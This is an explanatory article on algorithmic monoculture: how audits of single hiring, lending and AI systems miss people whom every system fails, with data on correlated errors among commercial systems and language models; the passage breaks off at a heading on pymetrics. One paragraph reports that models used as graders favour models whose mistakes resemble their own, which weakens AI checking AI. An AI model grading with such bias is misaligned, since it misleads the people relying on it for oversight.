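# Why evaluations of single AI systems miss harms that build up across many of them

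## What an audit of a single system measures

Employers, banks and public agencies use software to judge people. A retailer may use a program to score job applicants and pass only the high scorers on to a manager, and a lender may leave most loan decisions to a statistical model. Companies and regulators audit these systems because they make mistakes, and may make more of them about some groups than about others. The usual audit is a per-system evaluation, in which the auditor collects one system's decisions on a set of cases and works out how often it was wrong and how its decisions differed across groups. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) points out that most machine learning research also studies one model at a time.

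People looking for work encounter several systems. They apply to a dozen employers, and whether they end up with a job depends on all the answers together. Even if every system has passed its audit, an applicant may still have no offers. To detect this, an evaluator has to look at all the systems a person encounters in one area of life and count what the person gets in total. This is called an ecosystem-level evaluation.

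Most of these decisions involve a deployer and a vendor. The deployer is the employer, lender or agency that uses a system to decide. The vendor built the system and may have sold it to many deployers. An auditor who works for one deployer normally sees only that deployer's applicants.

### Error rates and selection rates

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job at a company, and 80 of the 200 could do it well. The company's screening system sends 85 applicants on to an interview, of whom 64 are good candidates and 21 are not. It has rejected 16 of the 80 good candidates, a false negative rate of 20%, and let through 21 of the 120 unsuitable ones, a false positive rate of 17.5%. In total, 37 of its 200 decisions were wrong, an overall error rate of 18.5%. The false negatives matter most to applicants, because these are people who lost a chance at a job they could have done.

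To calculate any of these figures, the auditor has to know which applicants could do the job. An employer learns how the people it hires perform, but it seldom learns anything about the people it rejects. Audits of hiring therefore rely heavily on the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system accepts, which can be calculated without knowing who could do the job. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the system sends 50 of the men and 35 of the women to interview, the selection rates are 50% and 35%.

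US federal agencies compare such rates using the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which they have used since 1978. An agency divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treats a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower selection rate for one group. Here the ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70, which is below the threshold. If the system had sent 42 women to interview instead of 35, the ratio would have been 0.84 and the company would have passed. A low ratio does not settle the matter. According to Mondaq's summary of the framework, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must carry out a formal validation study to show that the procedure relates to the job.

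The rule's legal footing is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9 opinion that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act in the workplace, has moved to rescind its own interpretive rules. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC said other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Experts consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) warned employers against dropping their adverse-impact analysis. Even in full force, the four-fifths rule applies to one employer's selection procedure, and its result would be the same whatever other employers did with the same applicants.

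Computer scientists have devised finer tests, such as equal opportunity, which requires a system to accept qualified people in every group at the same rate. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) side with a growing number of scholars who object to such formal tests because the tests evaluate each decision separately, while people encounter decision-making systems repeatedly. A better fairness formula does not meet this objection if the auditor still applies it to one system at a time.

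### Three companies and ten candidates

Toups and colleagues give an example in which three companies are hiring and there are ten great candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten. Each company's false negative rate is therefore 20%, whether all three reject the same two people or each rejects a different pair.

| | All three reject the same two | Each rejects a different two |
|---|---|---|
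| False negative rate at every company | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptances, all companies together | 24 | 24 |
| Candidates with three acceptances | 8 | 4 |
| Candidates with two acceptances | 0 | 6 |
| Candidates with no acceptance | 2 | 0 |

An auditor who visits the companies in turn will record a 20% error rate at each one in either version. Adding the reports together does not help, since both versions have six wrong rejections in total. The versions differ in how those rejections fall on people, and to see that the auditor needs an outcome matrix, a table with one row per person and one column per system. From the error rates alone, the auditor can conclude only that the share of good candidates rejected by all three companies is between zero and 20%.

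Group comparisons can miss this harm too. Suppose five of the ten candidates are men and five are women, and the two rejected by every company are a man and a woman. Each company then accepts 80% of the men and 80% of the women, so the four-fifths ratio is a perfect 1.0 at all three, even though two qualified people have no offer.

Even when the number of rejections is the same, it matters how they are distributed, because acceptances are not all worth the same to the person who gets them. The first job offer brings a wage. A second brings some choice and perhaps a better bargaining position, but a person can usually take only one of the two jobs. Toups and colleagues explain this with marginal utility, the extra benefit from one more unit of something. Going from no acceptances to one is typically worth much more than going from one to two.

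In an invented example, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten candidates. One acceptance is worth 10 points to a candidate, two are worth 11 and three are worth 11.5. If the companies all reject the same pair, eight people have 11.5 points each and two have none, for a total of 92. If they reject different pairs, four people have 11.5 points each and six have 11, for a total of 112. The companies make six mistakes in both cases. The totals would be equal, and the average error rate would adequately describe the harm, only if every further acceptance were worth as much as the first.

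A person whom one system has misjudged can also go elsewhere, without regulators having to do anything. Toups and colleagues call this informal redress, as when a patient asks for a second doctor's opinion or a customer switches banks. It works only if somebody else reaches a different answer. The same reasoning applies to products. Someone choosing among three voice assistants needs only one that understands their speech.

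A person faces systemic exclusion when every system they meet gives them a bad outcome. Toups and colleagues use the term "systemic failure" because they count errors. "Exclusion" is broader because it also covers people whom every employer refused for reasons that may have been sound. The example Toups and colleagues give also assumes that a company can accept every candidate it rates highly. Real employers have a limited number of posts, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, base much of their argument against the worry about systemic exclusion on that limit.

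### Where the concern came from

In the best-known case, Kyle Behm, an engineering student in Georgia, applied online in 2012 for hourly jobs at seven chains: Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreen and Yum Brands. He had held similar jobs and knew someone at the local Kroger, but all seven turned him down. Weber and Dwoskin (2014) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Are workplace personality tests fair?* that a Kroger employee told Behm he had scored "red" on the application's personality test, a sign that he might ignore customers when upset. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed disability discrimination complaints with the EEOC against all seven companies.

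Companies that sold such tests said at the time that their own studies showed no adverse impact by race or gender, but there was little research on disability. So a test could do well on the comparisons its seller chose and still screen out an applicant like Behm at every employer that used it.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, retold the story in a 2016 book as a warning about scale. In her version, which Hedden and Raghavan summarise, Behm learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. In the newspaper report, Weber and Dwoskin traced only two of the seven tests, Kroger's and PetSmart's, to the same vendor. Unicru created both, and Kronos, which bought Unicru in 2006, administered them. Weber and Dwoskin named no supplier for the other five. Vendors also let employers customise the scoring, so even a shared test could have given Behm different scores at different companies.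 Nobody has shown that a test caused each of the seven refusals. The case illustrates how exclusion through a shared product might look to an applicant, but it is weak evidence that this happened at all seven companies.

The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa named the problem "algorithmic blackballing", though she had a particular mechanism in mind. Her 2021 paper, *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, describes an applicant, John, whose profile stays on a hiring platform after a rejection. When John applies again, even for a different job, the platform revives the old profile, which becomes the basis for another rejection. John may have earned a new qualification, but he gets no chance to present it. Ajunwa adds that no law stops platforms from selling such profiles, so one employer's rejection can follow an applicant to the next. These employers share a stored record, but they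 could each score it with different software. Later writers, including Hedden and Raghavan, use her phrase more loosely for any case in which employers share an algorithm and reject the same person.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman supplied the moral argument, which starts with a concession. A hiring manager who rejects every application set in a certain typeface is being silly and will lose some good people. But Creel and Hellman deny that this wrongs the applicants, provided the typeface is not a stand-in for something like race and the manager has made no promise about how the choice will be made. An employer has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Other managers also have different quirks, so an applicant rejected by one can try another.

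If one piece of software replaces a thousand managers, it applies its own quirks everywhere, perhaps including a pattern it picked up by accident from its training data. An applicant rejected because of those quirks has nowhere left to try. Creel and Hellman see the moral problem more in this reach than in the silliness of the criterion. Shutting someone out of most jobs or most loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an accidental pattern cannot provide one. Even a criterion that serves the employer may not justify such wide exclusion. The argument applies whether or not the excluded people belong to a protected group, and Jain and colleagues note that Creel and Hellman consider such exclusion unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

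Algorithmic monoculture is when many deployers rely on the same or similar models. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. When deployers use different models, it is called polyculture.

Monoculture is only one way harm can build up while each system looks acceptable alone. Models that different companies built separately may fail the same people, for instance because they share a component such as training data. Each lender may treat qualified applicants from every group alike, yet the market as a whole may still be unfair. A wrong entry in one credit file can count against a person in many decisions, including some that aren't about credit. A welfare agency may pass its suspicion of a claimant to another agency, which acts on it without new evidence. When one AI system takes its input from another,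 an early mistake can pass to later systems, which then work correctly on false information.

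## Counting the people whom every system fails

Toups and colleagues used the outcome matrix to measure how often commercial systems all fail the same case. The matrix has a column for each system and a row for each person, though in their tests each row stands for a recording, a photograph or a piece of text. A cell contains 1 if the system got that case wrong and 0 if it got it right.

The average of a column is that system's error rate, which a per-system evaluation would also find. The rows contain information that such an evaluation misses. A row of all 1s is a case that every system failed, and the share of such rows is the systemic failure rate.

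That share is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the systems are, since three poor systems will often fail the same person by coincidence. Toups and colleagues therefore compare it with an independence baseline, the share of cases that every system would fail if the systems' errors were statistically unrelated. They calculate the baseline by multiplying the error rates, so for two systems that each err 10% of the time, it is 1%.

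The same assumption gives the probability of every possible number of failures, from none to all. These probabilities form a Poisson-binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads from tossing several coins, each with its own bias.

### Three systems listening to spoken digits

One of the test sets, DIGIT, has about 2,000 recordings of people saying a digit. Microsoft's speech system got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the errors were unrelated, all three systems would get about 2.7% of the recordings wrong (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472) and about 31% right. On the remaining two-thirds, the user would get a mixture of right and wrong answers.

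All three systems failed together on 12.9% of the recordings, or roughly 258, compared with the 53 the baseline predicts. They also succeeded together more often than the baseline predicts, so they disagreed on fewer recordings.

The figure could not have gone above 21.7%, the share of recordings that Microsoft's system got wrong, because that share includes every recording that all three systems got wrong. The other two systems both failed on 59% of the recordings that Microsoft's got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have failed on only 12% of them, and a user whom the best product misheard could nearly always have switched to one that worked.

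### Nine commercial systems, 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues took these decisions from HAPI, another team's audit, which recorded how commercial systems labelled standard test sets in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They used nine systems, three for each of three tasks. Those from Amazon, Baidu and Google judge whether a text is positive or negative, those from Face++, Google and Microsoft name the emotion on a face, and those from Google, IBM and Microsoft recognise speech. On all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than the baseline predicts. The table shows five of these datasets. The expected share is the product of the three error rates.

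| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected share failed by all | Observed share failed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (takeaway reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

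The observed share of cases that every system gets wrong can be compared with the expected share as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice affects how bad a dataset looks. On FLUENT, the observed share is only about one recording in a hundred, but that is some 260 times the expected share. On EXPW, the observed share is about five times the expected share but exceeds it by 14.5 percentage points. When systems are accurate, the expected share is tiny, so almost any overlap in their failures produces an enormous ratio. Evaluators should therefore report the two shares themselves.

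These are also test cases, not real applications for jobs or loans. If three products mishear someone saying "seven", that person can say it again. The study established that commercial systems failed together far more often than chance would explain, but it did not count people who lost a job or a loan. To count them, an evaluator needs applicants' records, which come up later in connection with hiring. The products are also several generations old now, so their error rates are weak evidence about current software.

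### Who gains when a system improves

Because HAPI covers three years, Toups and colleagues could also ask who benefited when a vendor improved its product. They took every instance in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, and looked at the cases the system had got wrong in the first year. On average, 27% of these were cases that both other systems had also got wrong. Among the cases that the improved system went on to correct, the proportion was only about 10%, so most of the benefit went to cases that at least one competitor already handled.

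Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text is the starkest example. Between 2020 and 2021, its error rate on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 reviews. Toups and colleagues report no net improvement on the reviews that both competitors had failed. Amazon's system corrected 78 reviews that all three systems had previously got wrong, but it started misjudging 78 others that both competitors were already failing. The number of reviews that all three systems got wrong stayed the same, although many of the reviews in that group changed.

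This can happen even if the vendor has not neglected anyone. If some cases are difficult for any system, an improving system will tend to fix the easier cases first, and competitors will usually have fixed those already. The result still matters to an auditor, who would have recorded Amazon's update simply as progress.

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) found something similar for groups of speakers. It compared 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time, and for some accents a newer generation's word error rate was as much as 65 percentage points higher than an older one's. Because the study compared groups, it doesn't show how many individual speakers all 16 systems failed.

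### Skin lesions, models and dermatologists

Toups and colleagues then applied the method to medicine, where a second opinion is a normal safeguard. They used 656 photographs of skin lesions from the Diverse Dermatology Images collection. A biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. Two well-known models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged every photograph, giving one outcome matrix for the models and one for the dermatologists.

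On these photographs, the two models failed together more often than expected from their baseline, and the two dermatologists exceeded their own baseline by more. A second dermatologist was therefore a less independent check on the first than one model was on the other.

The models differed from the doctors when Toups and colleagues divided the photographs by skin tone. For the darkest skin, the share of lesions that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline. For the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points below. For the doctors, the difference from the baseline did not vary significantly with skin tone. Earlier work on the same photographs had already found that both models and doctors were less accurate on dark skin. The new finding was that when one model misjudged a patient with dark skin, the other was also less likely to be correct.

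This finding rests on two models and few photographs. The three skin-tone groups are similar in size, with around 220 images each, so 8.2 points is about 18 images. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four other models, including recent ones, on the same collection. They found accuracy gaps of 10 to 18 points between the groups, but no consistent pattern in which group did worst. A model trained on cancer images did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose vision model did worst on the darkest. With only 55 to 77 test images per group, they avoid strong claims about this pattern. They did not count joint failures, so their results do not refute the earlier finding, but it would be rash to assume that it holds for other models.

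### What if some cases are simply harder?

The obvious objection to the independence baseline is that cases differ in difficulty. Suppose three systems each err on 20% of cases. A quarter of the cases are hard, and each system fails on 65% of those and 5% of the rest. Within each group, the systems' errors are independent. All three systems will then fail together on about 27% of the hard cases and almost none of the easy ones, or 6.9% of all cases. That is more than eight times the independence baseline of 0.8%, even though the systems share no flaw other than doing worse on the same hard cases.

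Toups and colleagues knew this and still used independence as their baseline. It corrects for the systems' error rates, which makes different markets comparable, and it requires no assumption about how the systems are related. They argue that difficulty depends on the observer. Some photographs are easy for people but hard for models, or hard for only one kind of model, so a baseline that adjusted for difficulty would depend on whose difficulty it used. They also point out that the cause of the failures makes no difference to someone whom every system has failed.

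In an appendix, Toups and colleagues try the alternative by dividing the cases into hard and easy, much as in the invented example, and searching for the division that best reproduces each dataset. Typically, about a quarter of the cases would have to be around three and a half times as error-prone as the average. They call such values quite extreme, but that is a matter of judgement, since plenty of real tests contain a minority of very hard items. The better reason for caution is that the same cases must be hard for all the systems, and this agreement could come from the way the systems were built as easily as from the cases.

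They also looked for outside evidence of how difficult the images were. Ten people had labelled each photograph in one of the face datasets. Joint failures were more common where the labellers disagreed, but they exceeded the baseline even for photographs on which nearly everyone agreed. The skin lesion images supported the objection more strongly. On the 356 images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models failed together no more often than expected by chance. The excess appeared on images the doctors misjudged, including the 155 that both got wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because difficulty was defined by just two doctors.

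Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) took the objection much further in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalyzed data from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), whose *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. When Jo and colleagues added a difficulty score for each question, estimated from how well the models had done on it, most of the excess agreement across 72 language models and 14,042 exam questions disappeared. Some pairs of models now seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

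In their next experiment, however, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone. Those models no longer looked alike, because the calculation treated any question they all missed as hard. As the researchers added other developers' models, the resemblance among OpenAI's models came back. A difficulty score learned from similar systems can hide the similarity an evaluator is looking for. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

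They advise deciding on theoretical grounds how much agreement to treat as normal, repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the answers differ. The rate of joint failures is the same under every baseline (12.9% on DIGIT). The baseline matters for claims that the systems share a defect, or that less similar systems would have failed fewer people.

One way out of the circle is to use people to measure difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 human annotators, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

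A majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, while Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent voters would be right roughly 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, accounted for 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Difficulty for humans therefore explains little of the gap on this task. But it may not capture what is hard for a language model, and when annotators disagree about a pair, a model can be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority of them.

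### Measurements on newer systems

Systems from 2025 and 2026 still fail on the same inputs, but how often they do so varies greatly with the task. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed recordings to eleven current speech recognition systems in October and November 2026. Of 220 clips in languages other than English, 21 had a word error rate above 30% on all eleven systems. Twenty of these were among the 40 clips in Emirati or Saudi Arabic, and one was among the other 180. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a system can lose marks for a reasonable transcription. Even so, a speaker of Emirati Arabic would get little warning of these failures from an average over all 220 clips.

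In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven assistants, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays. All seven failed the same 11 cases. Their individual failure rates ran from 75% to 84%, so if they had failed independently, about six shared failures would be expected. On one hip X-ray, every assistant missed the same second fracture. The physicians who assembled the test chose cases they expected the assistants to fail, so the results don't show how often all seven would fail in ordinary consultations. Sharma and colleagues did not test doctors on the same cases.

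*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest recent count. Sixty-seven models all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. On hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63, or 7.9%. Chen used a stricter baseline than independence that accounted for the correlation between every pair of models, and it predicted only 2.3% for the mathematics problems. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 17 and 5 joint failures.

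Chen also explains why an evaluator cannot work out joint failure from how closely each pair of systems agrees. Suppose three systems each assess the same four applicants and fail two of them, and every pair of systems has exactly one failed applicant in common. One applicant might pass everywhere while the other three each fail at two systems, or one might fail everywhere while the other three each fail at one. The error rates and pairwise comparisons are the same in both cases, but only in the second does every system reject the same person. The evaluator therefore has to keep each applicant's result from every system and count the applicants who fail at all of them.

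The count also depends on the form of the test. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then asked 79 of the questions again without the answer options, and every model failed the same 10 (12.7%). When dozens of models choose among a few options, one of them can easily guess correctly. Adding systems to the pool can also lower the count but never raise it, so a realistic evaluation would include about as many systems as a person would actually try, which is far fewer than 67 models or lenders.

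Other results suggest that it is uncommon for every model to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 was less accurate than the best single model. Someone who consulted all 15 would nearly always get a correct answer from at least one, but might not be able to tell which answer was correct.

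In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) studied decisions closer to those that employers and lenders make. They ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, on the premise that institutions will increasingly use such models for consequential decisions. They found that the models resembled one another but rarely all shut out the same person. A single model's decisions also changed somewhat when Gorecki and Hardt reworded its instructions, so two employers using the same model might reject different applicants.

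## Why separately built models fail the same people

Competing companies often build their models from the same components. A vendor of résumé-screening software may adapt a base model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. A rival may use the same base model, or one trained on many of the same web pages. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They called this the component-sharing hypothesis.

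### Shared training data

Suppose one person in 1,000 is a good candidate with an unusual career path, and several employers train their models on the same 1,000 past records. The chance that the records include no such candidate is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Without one, the models have no evidence to distinguish these candidates from unsuitable ones, so all the employers may reject them even though each model is highly accurate overall. If three employers had each collected 1,000 records of their own, the chance of all three sets missing the group would be about 5%.

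The example follows a proof by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Training usually involves some randomness, so an employer could retrain on the same records and get a slightly different model. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining can help when an error came from that randomness. It does not help when the records leave out a group, because every new model has the same gap. In that case, the remedy is more data. With 5,000 shared records, the chance of missing the group in the example falls below 1%.

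Bommasani and colleagues used standard fairness benchmarks to test the effect of sharing training data. They trained several models on either the same data or non-overlapping portions, then compared how often all the models failed the same person with the rate expected if their failures were independent. Sharing data generally made joint failure more common relative to that expected rate, with some exceptions. The effect was usually larger for individuals than for groups, so an auditor who compared only group averages would have underestimated it.

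### Shared base models and similar designs

The results for shared base models were mixed. In the image experiments, some models were trained from scratch and others started from a common base model. The models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, when they should have had the fewest if a shared base model were the main cause of joint failure.

How developers adapted the base model also mattered. Linear probing, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small final layer, led to more joint failure than finetuning, which adjusts the base model itself. The hypothesis predicts this, because linear probing preserves more of the shared component. But an evaluator who knows only that two vendors use the same base model cannot predict how often their products will fail the same people.

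Models of the same type can also make similar errors. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models on the same census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. When the researchers widened the comparison to other kinds of model, they found that the random forests shared more errors than the difficulty of the cases could explain. Since all 57 models had learned from the same data, the extra shared errors must have had another source, most likely the random forests' common design.

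Buyers often cannot find out what two products have in common. Kim and colleagues compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one large test, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, but the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

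### Choosing the same wrong answer

That pair was an extreme case in a much larger comparison. Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
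|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most questions on Hugging Face have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected.

The expected rates assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a well-written test. Suppose one wrong option accounts for 70% of wrong answers and the other two for 15% each. When two unrelated models both err, they would then choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time, close to the 60% observed on HELM. Part of the excess may therefore come from the questions, as Jo and colleagues also found when they allowed for difficulty. Where every model chooses the same plausible wrong option, replacing one model with another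 would not help.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair, such as having the same developer, is associated with higher agreement when the other features stay the same. The table gives the differences in percentage points. The last row is the sum of three estimates, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination of the two.

| Feature of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
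|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same architecture (basic design) | no data | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On HELM, two accurate models from different companies would typically share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. The regression cannot establish why. HELM includes many proprietary models whose design and training data are secret, so part of the apparent effect of accuracy may come from components that the best models share. Accurate models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so appeal more to accurate models.

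Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure, CAPA. It divides two models' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the highest score. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the excess is 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, a score of 0.42. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers when that information is available.

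Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mamba, an alternative to the usual language-model architecture, did not seem to add much diversity. The researchers describe this work on causes as preliminary. CAPA, like Kim's measure, treats all wrong options as equally likely.

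### Whether newer models are converging further

If models become more similar as they become more accurate, each generation should share more errors than the last. Neither study tested this directly, because both compared stronger models with weaker ones and did not follow vendors from year to year. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés. The errors of a vendor's latest models were not significantly more correlated after the researchers controlled for how well each model matched human ratings.

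In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models from 20 providers and found that models from different makers still had many errors in common and little useful variety. They scored each pair of models by how differently the two constructed their answers to open-ended prompts, then used the scores to pick diverse groups of five. When answering separate test questions by majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen without regard to diversity, a reduction of only about one wrong answer in ten.

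In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main reason, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%.

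*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests that the models converge because they have similar architectures, learned from much the same internet text, and were trained towards similar habits by human feedback. But forecasting errors are a poor test of shared flaws. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, although none of them did anything wrong.

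The resemblance between models is also uneven. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored leading models on 62 tasks and found one group whose results rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90. On the tasks that best separated the models, another group deviated far less, with scores below 30%, compared with above 80% for the first. So current models still share many errors, but it is unclear whether the overlap is growing.

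### Twenty firms and sixty applicants

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring markets to see what shared errors might do to job applicants. They used 60 real résumés, 30 real job descriptions and 20 language models from five companies. Each model scored how well each résumé fitted each job. In each simulated market, every firm was hiring for the same job and interviewed the 15 applicants it ranked highest, a quarter of the total.

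If a firm picked 15 of the 60 applicants to interview at random, each applicant would have a 75% chance of not getting an interview. With 20 such firms, the chance of getting no interviews at all would be 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants, or about 12 of the 60, got no interview from any of the 20 firms.

If every firm had used the same model, the same 15 people would have received all the interviews and the other 75% would have received none. Using models from a single company, or only the latest model from each company, excluded somewhat more people than using a random mix, but these differences were small compared with the effect of every firm using one model.

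The 20% counts every applicant whom all the firms rejected, qualified or not. The researchers rated only 450 of the 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs by hand, and the exclusion rate does not use those ratings. The résumés came from three fields, with 20 each from general IT, web development, and consulting or finance. Since all the firms in a market were filling the same job, about two-thirds of the applicants came from a different field, and any competent recruiter would rank many of them low. If 20 firms judged every applicant perfectly, they would all choose the same 15 people, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interview. The random baseline of 0.3% describes firms that ignore the résumés, so comparing the language models with it may make them look worse than they are.

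The simulation also places no limit on how many firms can pursue the same person. Real workers take one job, and a firm whose first choice goes elsewhere can move down its list. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation with those limits, and hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. The first simulation still shows that 20 firms with a mixture of models give applicants far fewer separate chances than 20 unrelated decisions would.

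### What a different vendor changes

An employer that buys from a different vendor than its competitors does reduce the overlap. In Kim's simulation, moving from one shared model to a random mixture of models cut the share of applicants who got no interview from 75% to about 20%.

But much of that benefit may come from changing the model rather than the provider. Chen measured error correlations among 15 models from nine providers, including several released in 2026. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

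Even a clear drop in correlation may spare few people from being failed by both systems, because joint failure also depends on each system's error rate. If both systems have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of cases both get wrong is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Suppose each system errs on 20% of cases. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failure from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

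In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found shared errors among 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

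Buying a second vendor's model to check the first one's decisions is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Before relying on a second product, an employer should run both on the same past applicants and count the good candidates whom both reject. Changing vendors helps the applicant with the unusual career path only if the new model has learned to recognise people like them.

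## Hiring: what one vendor's records show

A simulation with 60 résumés can only suggest what happens to real job applicants. To find out, researchers need the results that the same people got from several employers, which a vendor that screens applicants for many employers can provide. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed four years of records from pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen applicants for large employers. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on the 2022 paper that proposed the component-sharing hypothesis. The company supplied the records voluntarily and could have confidential information removed from the paper, but could not veto or change the findings.

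### How pymetrics screened applicants

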